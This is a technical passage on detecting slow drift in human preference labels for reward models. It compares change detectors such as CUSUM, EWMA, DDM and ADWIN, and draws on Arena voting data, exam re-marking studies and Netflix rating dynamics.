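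To compare switching with lapses, the researchers counted how often a mouse chose the same side more than five times in a row. This happened 6,111 times in 181,530 choices. They then simulated 100 datasets from each model. Fifteen datasets from the switching model had at least as many long runs as the real data. None from either of the two lapse models did, because random lapses don't come in long enough streaks. The switching model still usually produced too few long runs, so it probably missed something too.

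They also checked whether the switching model would predict best no matter what process had produced the data. When they simulated five datasets of 3,240 choices from a lapse model, the lapse model predicted best in all five. The method can therefore identify random lapses, but this check doesn't show how it would perform on mice that changed gradually.

These results are good evidence that researchers can tell gradual change from switching if they have thousands of choices from each individual and many switches to learn from. A company usually has far fewer labels from each rater, and most changes of mind happen once. The mice also kept returning to their earlier strategies. A mouse that favours the left for 50 trials and then goes back to watching the stimulus is more like a rater whose attention has lapsed than one who has come to value different answers. Such a lapse counts as rater noise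 here, even though it starts and stops abruptly.

*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* points out that earlier work of this kind didn't account for changes in the animal's environment. Label streams have the same problem. If a company starts sending its raters more medical questions one Monday, a switching model that leaves out the topic may infer that every rater changed strategy that day.

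## Do change detectors notice slow drift in time?

The tests so far work on a finished record, but a company that is still collecting labels would rather detect a change as it happens. An online change detector updates a running statistic after each label, or each week, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes a sensible way to choose the threshold, which is to set a tolerable false alarm rate, find the threshold that gives it, and then work out the delay.

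### Why a slope takes so much longer

Suppose the detector knows the old preference exactly. A label whose average has shifted by d adds d²/σ² to the evidence of a change, where σ² is the variance of a single label, and the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches c. After a jump of size δ, every label adds the same amount, so

delay after a jump = c·σ² / δ²

On a slope of b per label, the first labels have hardly shifted and add almost nothing. The evidence after n labels is the sum of b²i²/σ² for i from 1 to n, or about b²n³/(3σ²), so

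delay on a slope = (3·c·σ² / b²)^(1/3)

In the company example, σ² is about 0.24. With c = 10, detecting the jump from 0.60 to 0.70 takes 240 labels, or 2.4 weeks. The steady climb has a slope of 0.10/5,200, or about 0.00002 per label, and detecting it takes 2,700 labels, or 27 weeks. By then the chance of choosing the cautious answer has risen by 0.05, half the year's total increase.

The cube root makes the delay on a slope hard to shorten. If the company collected four times as many labels a week, the wait after the jump would fall from 2.4 weeks to 0.6, but the wait on the climb would fall only from 27 weeks to 17. The cube root also means that when drift is slower, the preference moves less before the alarm. A climb eight times slower takes four times as long to detect, so the preference has moved half as far by then.

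Preference labels are unusually noisy data for change detection. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has an error variance of 0.05, a fifth of the variance here, so detecting the same jump in its error rate would take only about 50 observations.

### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

The oldest of the common detectors is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives its rule for upward changes:

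S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is 1 if the rater chose the cautious answer and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the old average, and k is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing has changed. A second sum does the same for downward changes.

The common settings of k = σ/2 and h = 4σ make little sense for single preference labels. An allowance of σ/2 suits a shift of one σ, which here would raise the chance from 0.60 to an impossible 1.09. For a jump of 0.10, a better allowance is half the jump, 0.05. The sum then rises by 0.05 per label after the jump, so it reaches a threshold of 12 after the 240 labels calculated above.

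That threshold is too low for most purposes. By a standard approximation, a stable stream would trigger a false alarm once every just under two years, so about four in ten stable years would contain one. Raising the threshold to 18 (c = 15) lengthens the interval between false alarms to more than 20 years. The delay in detecting the jump grows by half, to 3.6 weeks, while the delay the formula predicts for the climb grows only from 27 weeks to 31.

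*Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) recounts Lorden's result that no method with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The result assumes independent observations with one known distribution before the change and another after it, but during gradual drift the distribution keeps changing. When CUSUM is set for a jump of 0.10, its sum tends to fall until the chance passes 0.65, in week 26 of the climb. With a threshold of 18, the typical alarm comes around week 30.

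The Page–Hinkley test is for developers who don't know μ₀. It replaces the fixed reference with the average of all the labels so far:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − average_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

This is convenient, but the average moves with the preference.

### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks a recent average and raises an alarm when it strays too far from the old one. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, give the update and alarm rules as

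Z_t = (1 − λ)·Z_(t−1) + λ·x_t

alarm when Z_t > μ₀ + L·σ_Z

The weight λ sets how quickly older readings lose influence on the chart, σ_Z is the standard deviation of Z_t, and L controls how often false alarms occur. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) recommends such charts for small and gradual shifts, with λ between 0.15 and 0.25 and one false alarm in every 200 to 370 readings.

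For the company's weekly averages, an EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.9 has its upper alarm line 0.047 above the reference of 0.60. Counting both the upper and lower limits, it gives a false alarm about once in 370 weeks on a stable stream. The chart would typically catch the jump in three weeks and the climb in about 24. It catches the climb sooner than the CUSUM above, partly because that CUSUM is set for larger shifts and has fewer false alarms. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) cites a 1990 finding that EWMA can be as powerful as CUSUM for detecting a shift in a noisy average.

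Ross and colleagues monitored a classifier's errors without knowing the old error rate by using a running average of the error rate in place of μ₀. They assume changes are abrupt, and they adjust L as the estimate moves to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Their most cautious published setting allows one false alarm per 1,000 observations, which would be one every ten weeks for this company.

### DDM and EDDM

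Many detectors ignore the labels' average and follow a model's mistakes instead. For preference labels, a mistake is a comparison in which the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher score. The drift detection method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, computes the error rate p_i after i labels and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. Then it applies two rules:

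- Warning when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- Alarm when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

After an alarm, the developer retrains the model on the labels that arrived since the warning.

In the company example, DDM would miss the drift because it responds only to rising errors. A reward model that scores the cautious answer higher is wrong 40% of the time in the first week and 30% in the last, so its error rate falls as the preference shifts.

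If the preference moved the other way, from 0.70 to 0.60, the error rate would rise from 30% to 40%. Without chance variation, DDM would raise an alarm six weeks after a mid-year jump, but not until week 51 if the decline were steady. The steady decline takes longer to detect because DDM monitors the average error rate over the whole record and compares it with a minimum that already includes the first weeks of the decline.

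Gama and colleagues tested DDM on one dataset that they call gradual, although its circular boundary changes in small steps, holding each of four positions for 1,000 examples. With a neural network, DDM lowered the final error on this dataset only from 23.3% to 22.5%, compared with a fall from 35.1% to 0.2% on one of the abrupt datasets.

The early drift detection method (EDDM) was meant to do better on gradual change. It measures the distance between mistakes, which shrinks as a model gets worse. If p′ is the average number of labels from one error to the next and s′ is the standard deviation, EDDM tracks

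ratio = (p′ + 2s′) / (highest value of p′ + 2s′ so far)

Khan and Sadaoui say the method usually gives a warning below 0.95 and an alarm below 0.90, and they describe it as sensitive to noise. This sensitivity would be a severe problem with preference labels. After 100 labels, a reward model that is wrong 30% of the time has made about 30 errors, and the average distance between them has a standard error of 15%. A fall of 10% from the highest value would therefore often happen by chance.

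### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent labels that grows while nothing seems to have changed. It cuts the window into an older and a newer part in many different places and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. For a window of n labels cut into parts of n₀ and n₁, the published threshold is

√[ (1/2)·(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)·ln(4n/α) ]

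where α limits the false alarms and is usually 0.002.

On a steady climb, the averages before and after a cut differ by half the total rise, wherever the cut falls. After a full year, that difference is 0.05 for every cut of the company's 5,200 labels. The threshold is lowest for a cut in the middle, where it is 0.079, so ADWIN would usually detect nothing all year. If the climb continued at the same rate, the difference would not reach the threshold until about week 71. ADWIN would detect the mid-year jump after 11 weeks.

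Practical versions of ADWIN use the labels' actual variance and a smaller correction for the number of cuts, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. That is still above 0.05, and chance variation would then set off an alarm in some years.

### Bayesian online detection

Instead of a fixed alarm rule, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate how probable it is that the last change happened one label ago, two labels ago, and so on. The time since the last change is the run length, r. Each new label updates every possible run length in two ways:

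- The run continues: P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) · f_r · (1 − H)
- The run ends: P(0) ∝ Σ P(r) · f_r · H

Here f_r is the probability of the new label given the data in that run, and H, the hazard, is the chance of a change at any given label. The developer decides how to use the probabilities, for example by raising an alarm when a recent change becomes more likely than not.

Adams and MacKay applied their change detector to measurements from a borehole, stock returns from the Watergate years and the dates of mining disasters. Their model assumes that the averages before and after a change are unrelated, so it can represent only steps. Suppose the company expects one change a year and sets H, the probability of a change at each observation, to 1/5,200. Leaving out chance variation, the model's probability that a change has happened passes 50% about four weeks after the mid-year jump, but not until around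 week 44 of the gradual climb. Even at the end of the year, the model's probable dates for a jump in the climb would be spread over several months, although there was no jump.

### How a moving baseline absorbs drift

CUSUM can use a fixed record of the old preference as its baseline. Page–Hinkley and Ross and colleagues' chart have to estimate the baseline from the stream of labels. When the preference climbs steadily, the average of all past labels rises half as fast. After a year, the preference has moved by 0.10, but it is only 0.05 above that average.

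The table compares the two kinds of baseline, with a CUSUM threshold of 18 and the EWMA settings above. The dates on the climb are rough calculations that allow for chance variation.

| Detector | Baseline | Weeks to detect the mid-year jump | Typical alarm on the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Fixed at 0.60 | 3.6 | Week 30 |
| Page–Hinkley | Average of all labels so far | 4.2 | Week 46 |
| EWMA | Fixed at 0.60 | 3 | Week 24 |
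| EWMA | Average of all labels so far | 5 | Week 39 |

A moving baseline barely delays detection after a jump, because six months of old labels keep the baseline nearly constant for the first few weeks. During the gradual climb, it delays detection by about four months.

Short windows make slow drift harder to detect. Suppose the chance of choosing the cautious answer climbs steadily from 0.60 to 0.90 over three years. If a detector compares the latest eight weeks with the eight before them, the difference is only 0.015, less than one standard error. The difference never grows, so the detector can't distinguish the climb from chance variation at any point. The window method that Kolpaczki and colleagues designed for comparisons has the same weakness when its windows are short.

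Retraining can also hide drift. If the company updates its reward model every month on recent labels, the model adapts to the raters' changing standards and its error rate stays flat. This is good for the chatbot, but a developer who relies only on error rates would not learn that the standards had changed.

### What recent benchmarks found

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. The datasets with gradual change ranked mostly among the harder ones. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM gave fewer false alarms but responded more slowly.

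In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets. They tested the detectors on each dataset after tuning them on the other six. The table shows their results when one category's labels switched to another, which is the most similar of their four changes to a new preference. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent results with older ones, did best overall.

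| Detector | Abrupt changes found | Gradual changes found | Correct alarms under gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| DDM | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| CUSUM | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| Page–Hinkley | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| EWMA | 5% | 3% | 4% |

DDM's 78% is less impressive than it looks. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of a gradual change and a deadline after its end, a window twice as long as for an abrupt change. A detector that goes off constantly will score well under this rule, and 94% of DDM's alarms were false.

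Slow drift is probably harder to detect than these figures suggest. In this benchmark, "gradual" means that an old and a new rule coexist for 500 to 2,500 observations before the new one fully applies. Cerqueira and colleagues left out continuous change like the company's climb, which takes 5,200 labels.

Benchmark results for DDM also conflict. Iovine and colleagues call it conservative, but Oda (2026) found in *What Changed?* that at default settings it raised false alarms in 80% of runs with no change. The results probably differ because they depend on the model whose errors DDM monitors. Iovine and colleagues paired DDM with three different models on one dataset with gradual drift. The average interval between false alarms was about 238,000 observations with one model and 1,400 with another, and the average detection delay ranged from about 360 observations to 2,700. A published delay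 for DDM is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with a particular company's reward model.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from DDM shows that a reward model's error rate has risen, but not why, or whether the change was gradual or abrupt. Changes in raters' values, rater fatigue and a different mix of prompts can each raise the error rate, just as each can move the average label. The alarm is a correct detection in all three cases, since the stream did change.

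Oda used simulated data to demonstrate the problem with prompts. In one set of streams, the inputs changed while the rule linking them to labels stayed fixed, and detectors that track errors still raised alarms. A developer who retrained after each alarm would have used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Oda's own method trains two classifiers to tell old data from recent data. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses both the inputs and the labels. If the second does no better than the first, the labels still depend on the inputs as they did before. The method made no false alarms in 40 runs and identified the type of change correctly every time, with delays of 500 to 1,650 observations. With only 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. All the simulated changes were also abrupt.

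For preference labels, such a method would help distinguish changes in the prompts from changes in rater behaviour. It could not show whether raters' values had changed or the raters were tired, because both affect how labels depend on the answers. Separating those two causes requires the repeated questions and obvious comparisons described earlier.

### False alarms across many raters and topics

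Developers may want to know which raters have changed, and on which features of the answers, such as length or tone. If they keep a weekly chart for each of 40 raters on each of ten features, they will have 400 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm every 370 weeks on average, the developers will get about 56 false alarms a year even if no rater changes.

Ross and colleagues point out that a developer can learn little from a list of alarms without knowing the detector's false-alarm rate. Five alarms in 500 observations would be strong evidence of change if the detector averages one false alarm per 5,000 observations, but a detector that averages one per 100 would raise about five even if nothing had changed.

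Raising the threshold c makes false alarms much rarer with a moderate increase in detection delay, because the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with c. Raising c from 10 to about 18 makes false alarms 56 times rarer. It lengthens the delay by 80% after an abrupt jump but by only 22% during gradual drift.

Splitting the labels by rater delays detection more. A rater who supplies 130 labels a year would take nearly two years to provide the 240 labels needed to detect a jump of 0.10, and a climb of 0.10 a year would take about as long to detect. Charts for single raters can therefore show only large changes, and the company has to look for small ones in the pooled labels.

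### Settings that help with slow drift

The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of detector. With c = 10 in each case, a method that is given the starting value takes 27 weeks to detect the climb. A method that fits a trend line without being given that value takes 43 weeks, and one that compares the first half of the record with the second takes 47. All three have to keep the whole record, since a short window discards the early labels that reveal the change.

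A fixed reference must be accurate, however. If the company estimates it from the first four weeks, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.025. When the estimate is too low by that amount, the CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 20 years will give one in less than two years.

A smaller allowance also speeds up detection of a slope. If the allowance is cut from 0.05 to 0.02, and the threshold is raised to 35 to keep false alarms equally rare, the typical alarm on the climb comes about a month earlier. The delay after the jump grows only from 3.6 weeks to 4.4. But the smaller allowance makes the detector more sensitive to errors in the reference. If the reference were off by the same 0.025, false alarms would come about every 35 weeks. Reducing the reference's standard error to 0.005 would take 9,600 labels, almost two years' worth, from a period when the preference was known to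 be stable.

A trend statistic doesn't require a reference, but it also responds to seasonal cycles, to raters slowly gaining experience and to gradual changes in the mix of prompts. Using it only on anchor items removes the effect of the changing prompt mix, but leaves far fewer labels and delays detection.

The developer must also decide whether to move a fixed reference after an alarm. If it stays at 0.60, the detector will keep going off even after the company has accepted the new preference. If the developer moves it to the current value and the climb continues, more alarms will follow, some months apart. The log will then look like a record of separate changes on definite dates, although the preference moved at the same slow rate throughout.

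## What long records of human judgements show

Detecting slow drift requires a long record in which something stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu write that there is little evidence about how the people who judge AI change. They point out that most data come from a single moment, from chatbots that were themselves changing, or from people who knew which chatbot they were judging. Their study covers more than a year of votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Exam boards and film-rating services have kept longer records of human judgement, which have some of the same problems.

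### Votes on models that never changed

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site picks. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or declares both bad, and only then learns the models' names. Chen and colleagues took the public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were frozen. The frozen models were either dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or models whose developers had released a single fixed set of weights.

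The researchers gave each of the 2,231 pairs of models its own constant, so the trend reflects only how votes on the same pair changed:

chance of "both are bad" = usual level for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. That share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

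A plot of all the site's votes would have hidden this. Visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023.

### What could have caused the rise?

The table shows how the monthly rise changes when the researchers restrict the comparison.

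| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
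| Within each period between changes to the voting page | 1.03 | 0.31 |

If voters had become more careless, the stronger model in each pair would have won fewer of the decisive votes, and its share would have moved towards one half. Over seven and a half months in 2024, its share stayed at about 66.5%, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% range for the total change was 1.9 points either way. If the stronger model's lead were the same in every pair, this would rule out a fall in choice consistency of more than about 12%. Random clicking would also have spread votes evenly over the four buttons and raised the share of ties from 19% towards 25%, but that share didn't change.

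This evidence has two weaknesses. First, "both are bad" votes grew at the expense of decisive ones, which fell from roughly 70% of votes to 56% during 2024. If the missing decisive votes had been random, losing them should have raised the stronger model's share of the rest by about 4 points, so a flat share could hide a similar loss of consistency. Second, the stronger model's share fell during 2023 to 9.4 points below its May level before partly recovering, and growing noise would produce such a fall. The fall may mean little, because only 8% of the votes date from 2023 and the early ones cover few models, but the case against noise then rests on the 2024 votes.

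New, harsher voters could make the pool harsher on average without anyone changing their mind, but they couldn't produce a trend within individual voters' judgements. Chen and colleagues found such a trend among the 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month. These were 6% of voters but cast 29% of the votes.

A "voter" here is a network address, which the log stores in scrambled form. An office may appear as one voter, and someone who changes networks may appear as several. If harsher colleagues started using the site from the same office, that voter would seem to become harsher even though no individual had. This would have to happen at a great many addresses to explain the whole trend, but the log can't show how often it did.

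First votes also help to separate the effect of experience on the site from that of outside events, because the people casting them have no recorded experience. First-time voters in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than those in May 2023, while the rise for all votes was 17.8 points. Much of the change therefore seems to have come from outside the site, unless later arrivals were a different kind of person. Experience probably contributed too, since in any given month people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than those who hadn't.

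Programmers altered the voting page 56 times, and eleven of the changes were large. If a new layout had encouraged "both are bad" votes, their share should have jumped. At the eleven large changes, the share rose or fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points, the same as at 36 comparison dates. The only two statistically significant changes in the share were decreases.

The share rose more sharply at other times, by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when traffic surged in the last week of the record. Together, these jumps nearly equal the rise of about 14 points in 2024. Without the final week, the share still rose by 1.56 points a month, and it climbed in most months, including ones without such arrivals. The record is therefore stronger evidence of change than of smooth change. A comparison with a model of a few abrupt jumps would help, but the researchers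 don't report one.

**Harder prompts** are the most difficult explanation to exclude. People may have asked for more as they learned what chatbots could do. A language model had tagged every prompt for seven kinds of difficulty, using the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for these tags, and for language, code and mathematics, barely changed the trend. But the log contains no text, and two prompts with the same tags can differ greatly in difficulty.

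Chen and colleagues also estimated how much unrecorded features of the prompts could affect the trend. These features would have to distort the trend 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to account for all of it. That figure assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes, compared with 2.0% for the recorded features. If a complete description could explain 10%, unrecorded features as closely tied to the date as the recorded ones would cut the rise to 0.98 points a month.

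### Why comparisons can miss a rising standard

The study treats each vote as two judgements. The voter decides which answer is better and whether that answer meets a threshold, the lowest quality the voter will accept. If it doesn't, the voter rejects both. Raising the threshold makes this happen more often but doesn't change which answer is better.

Preference labels record only the first judgement. Suppose the cautious answer in the company example scores 1.41 and the bolder one 1.00. Suppose also that the chance of a rater accepting an answer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the difference between the answer's score and the threshold.

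| Threshold | Accept the cautious answer | Accept the bolder answer | Prefer the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The company's label stream would stay at 60% while its raters became much harder to satisfy. Raising the threshold is like lowering every score by the same amount. That doesn't affect comparisons, so no detector would find the change.

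Arena's ranking could have stayed flat even if people's preferences had changed, because it averages over pairs. If voters had come to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model would have gained votes in pairs where it wrote less and lost votes where it wrote more, and the gains and losses could have cancelled out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled share can stay flat in this way. To find such changes, a developer would have to track individual comparisons, or group them by features such as length and tone.

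Unlike comparisons, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reflect a rise in voters' threshold for approval, so a company that pools several years of these ratings will mix different standards. A voter who gave an answer a thumbs-up in 2023 may have rejected the same answer a year later.

### Correcting one model's votes with another's

A company that tracked its own frozen model on Arena would have seen more and more people reject its answers, and might have looked for a software fault. Chen and colleagues show how to avoid this mistake by re-anchoring, which means measuring the shift on other frozen models and subtracting it.

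For each of the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, the researchers estimated how much harsher votes became each month on pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted that amount from the votes on pairs that did. Suppose rejections rose from 15% to 21% on other pairs, and from 18% to 25% on pairs that included a company's model. Six of the seven points would be part of the general shift, and the remaining point might reflect a real decline in the company's model.

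Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models had significant upward trends, averaging 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19, with three models still trending significantly upward and one downward. The method never used a model's own pairs to estimate that model's correction, so this is good evidence that most of the drift was common to all the models.

The fact that re-anchoring removes the drift doesn't show that the drift came from the voters. If everyone started asking harder questions, rejections would rise on all pairs together, and re-anchoring would remove that rise too. A company checking its software can ignore the difference, but one that wants to know whether people's standards have changed would need anchor items with both the prompt and the answers fixed. On Arena, only the models were fixed, and visitors kept typing new prompts.

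Re-anchoring can also remove a change that the developer wants to measure. If people now need better answers to be satisfied, a measure of current satisfaction should fall. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the raw figure next to the corrected one, and asking raters both which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable.

### Is a higher standard a change in values?

Health researchers have had to answer a similar question, because seriously ill patients sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe three ways in which the meaning of a person's answers can change:

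- In recalibration, the person's internal standard moves. Someone who rated their back pain 5 out of 10 may call the same pain a 3 after experiencing a kidney stone.
- In reprioritization, some things come to matter more than others. After a disabling car crash, a person may care more about friendships than physical ability.
- In reconceptualization, the idea itself changes. After depression, someone may come to regard exhaustion as part of mental health.

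Only reprioritization is a change of values in the usual sense. Arena's results look more like recalibration, since people rejected more answers without changing which model they preferred overall. By the definition used here, a higher threshold isn't drift in the underlying preference, because A's lead over B stays the same. A chatbot trained only on comparisons could ignore a change in threshold, but one that decides whether a draft is good enough to send would have to account for it.

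Real cases are harder to classify because voters who became stricter about accuracy but not about style would behave much like voters who had come to care more about accuracy. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that a common statistical approach can mistake uneven recalibration (the first case) for reprioritization (the second), or the reverse. Arena voters may also have kept the same standards but learned to spot more mistakes, and the votes don't show whether this happened or their standards became stricter. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws, since a rater who has become more observant will catch more of the flaws.

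It is also unclear whether better chatbots raised voters' standards, which is the explanation the researchers prefer. The idea is plausible, because *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative health studies, links recalibration to comparisons with other people, earlier states of health and prior expectations. But the average strength of Arena's models rose almost perfectly in line with the date (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew over those months would fit as well. The site chooses which models voters see, which allows a better test of short-term effects. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote. This rules out a large momentary contrast effect, but standards could still have risen over months.

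### Marking the same exam twice

Unlike a patient's past pain, an old exam script can be judged again. The Press Association's *Element of Change* reported an early attempt at this in 1935. Fourteen experienced examiners marked 15 school scripts, then marked them again 12 to 19 months later. They changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit 92 times, which is 44% of 210 repeat verdicts if every examiner marked every script twice.

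This doesn't show that their standards had moved. All 15 scripts had originally received the same middling mark, so noise alone could have changed many of the verdicts.

Testing organisations now routinely re-mark old scripts, and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows how this can make examiners appear to drift when they haven't. Suppose scripts can score 1 or 2, and a second mark is equally likely to be either, whatever the first was. If the organisation re-marks 90 scripts that first scored 2 and 10 that scored 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the examiners seem to have become harsher. If it re-marks 20 that scored 2 and 80 that scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and they seem to have become more lenient, even though they behave the same way in both cases.

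The same thing can happen with anchor items. A company might select comparisons on which its raters chose the cautious answer in January. If each rater's chance of choosing it stays at 0.60, only 60% will choose it again in June, and the company could conclude that the other 40% had changed their minds.

Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by using second marks from the original occasion. For example, they take the scripts that first scored 2 and compare their new marks with the second marks that such scripts received at the time. They repeat this for each score and combine the results. In the company's case, a second judgement in January would also have favoured the cautious answer 60% of the time, so the method would find no change in June. In simulations, the best version of the method wrongly reported drift about 2% of the time when marking was stable, and detected 79% of the simulated changes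 on average. The ordinary test had far more false alarms unless the selected scripts matched the original spread of scores.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) used anchors within a single exam session. Medical examiners scoring live students also scored videos of other students. Some examiners saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when they came early and 18.6 when they came late. The videos were the same, so the examiners must have become harsher.

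The researchers found no trend across all the scores from the session, including those for live students. The videos made up a minority of the scores, and differences between students may have hidden a small shift in the examiners. Earlier studies that Yeates and colleagues cite found that examiners drifted towards leniency in one exam and strictness in another. A developer therefore can't correct for tiredness by assuming that it always makes raters harsher.

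Over longer periods, examiners seem fairly steady. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes research from 2019 on repeated rounds of school tests. Marking was relatively stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short English answers. For essays, it became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

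Arena drifted much more, but its voters are volunteers with no marking guide. Paid raters who work from written instructions may be more like examiners. If so, a company's labels would drift less than Arena did, though neither record is enough to tell.

### Three kinds of change in Netflix ratings

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed over 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Early in 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Individual customers also drifted slowly towards higher or lower ratings, and their ratings on any one day tended to cluster around a single value.

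Koren's model separates these effects by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + customer's leaning that day + film's standing at the time + match between customer and film

customer's leaning that day = usual leaning + slow trend + effect of that day

The table shows the typical error, in stars, when versions without the match term predicted later ratings. Each row adds one feature to the row above.

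| Feature added | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None (nothing changes over time) | 0.9799 | |
| Films' standing changes | 0.9771 | 0.0028 |
| Each customer has a slow trend | 0.9731 | 0.0040 |
| Each customer has single-day effects | 0.9605 | 0.0126 |

Single-day effects improved predictions about three times as much as slow trends did. Koren suggests that these daily effects reflect mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or different members of a household using the same account. The first two count as rater noise here. A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains why modelling daily effects helps to predict ratings on future days. If a customer gave unusually high ratings one evening, the model treats them as an effect of that evening rather than a lasting change.

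The slow trends in the table are changes in leniency, so most of them would cancel out if customers compared two films instead of rating each one. Koren's full model also allows tastes to change, for example from psychological thrillers to crime dramas. It predicted ratings better than a version with no changes over time, but Koren reports only the combined gain from all the time effects. The results are therefore clearer evidence of drift in how people used the stars than of drift in their tastes. Koren also kept only each customer's latest rating of a film, discarding earlier ratings that could have shown a change of mind directly.

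Koren considered three causes for the jump in 2004. New customers with less refined tastes might have joined, but customers who had been rating films since before 2003 showed the same jump. Netflix might have become better at recommending films people would like, or the meaning of the stars might have changed, for instance if the label for five stars had gone from "superb movie" to "loved it".

To compare the last two explanations, Koren plotted the parts of the model separately. The match between customers and films improved steadily from early 2004, as we would expect if recommendations had improved. The rest of the score jumped once and then levelled off, which fits a change in how people used the stars. The apparent single step in the average was therefore probably a step and a slope that began at about the same time. Koren suggested that the new labels caused the step, but only as a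 guess.

Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight. Predictions improved as this reduction got smaller, and were best with no reduction, even though customers had changed. An old rating may be a poor guide to what someone wants now, but it still helps show which films appeal to the same people. The average customer had given only about 200 ratings, so losing that information made predictions worse.

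This result conflicts with the simulations of Son and colleagues, but their largest gains from discounting came when everyone's preferences changed at once. Netflix customers changed separately and in different directions, and they still liked much of what they had liked before. A company whose raters change this way would probably do better to keep all its labels at full weight and model a separate trend for each rater, as Koren did.
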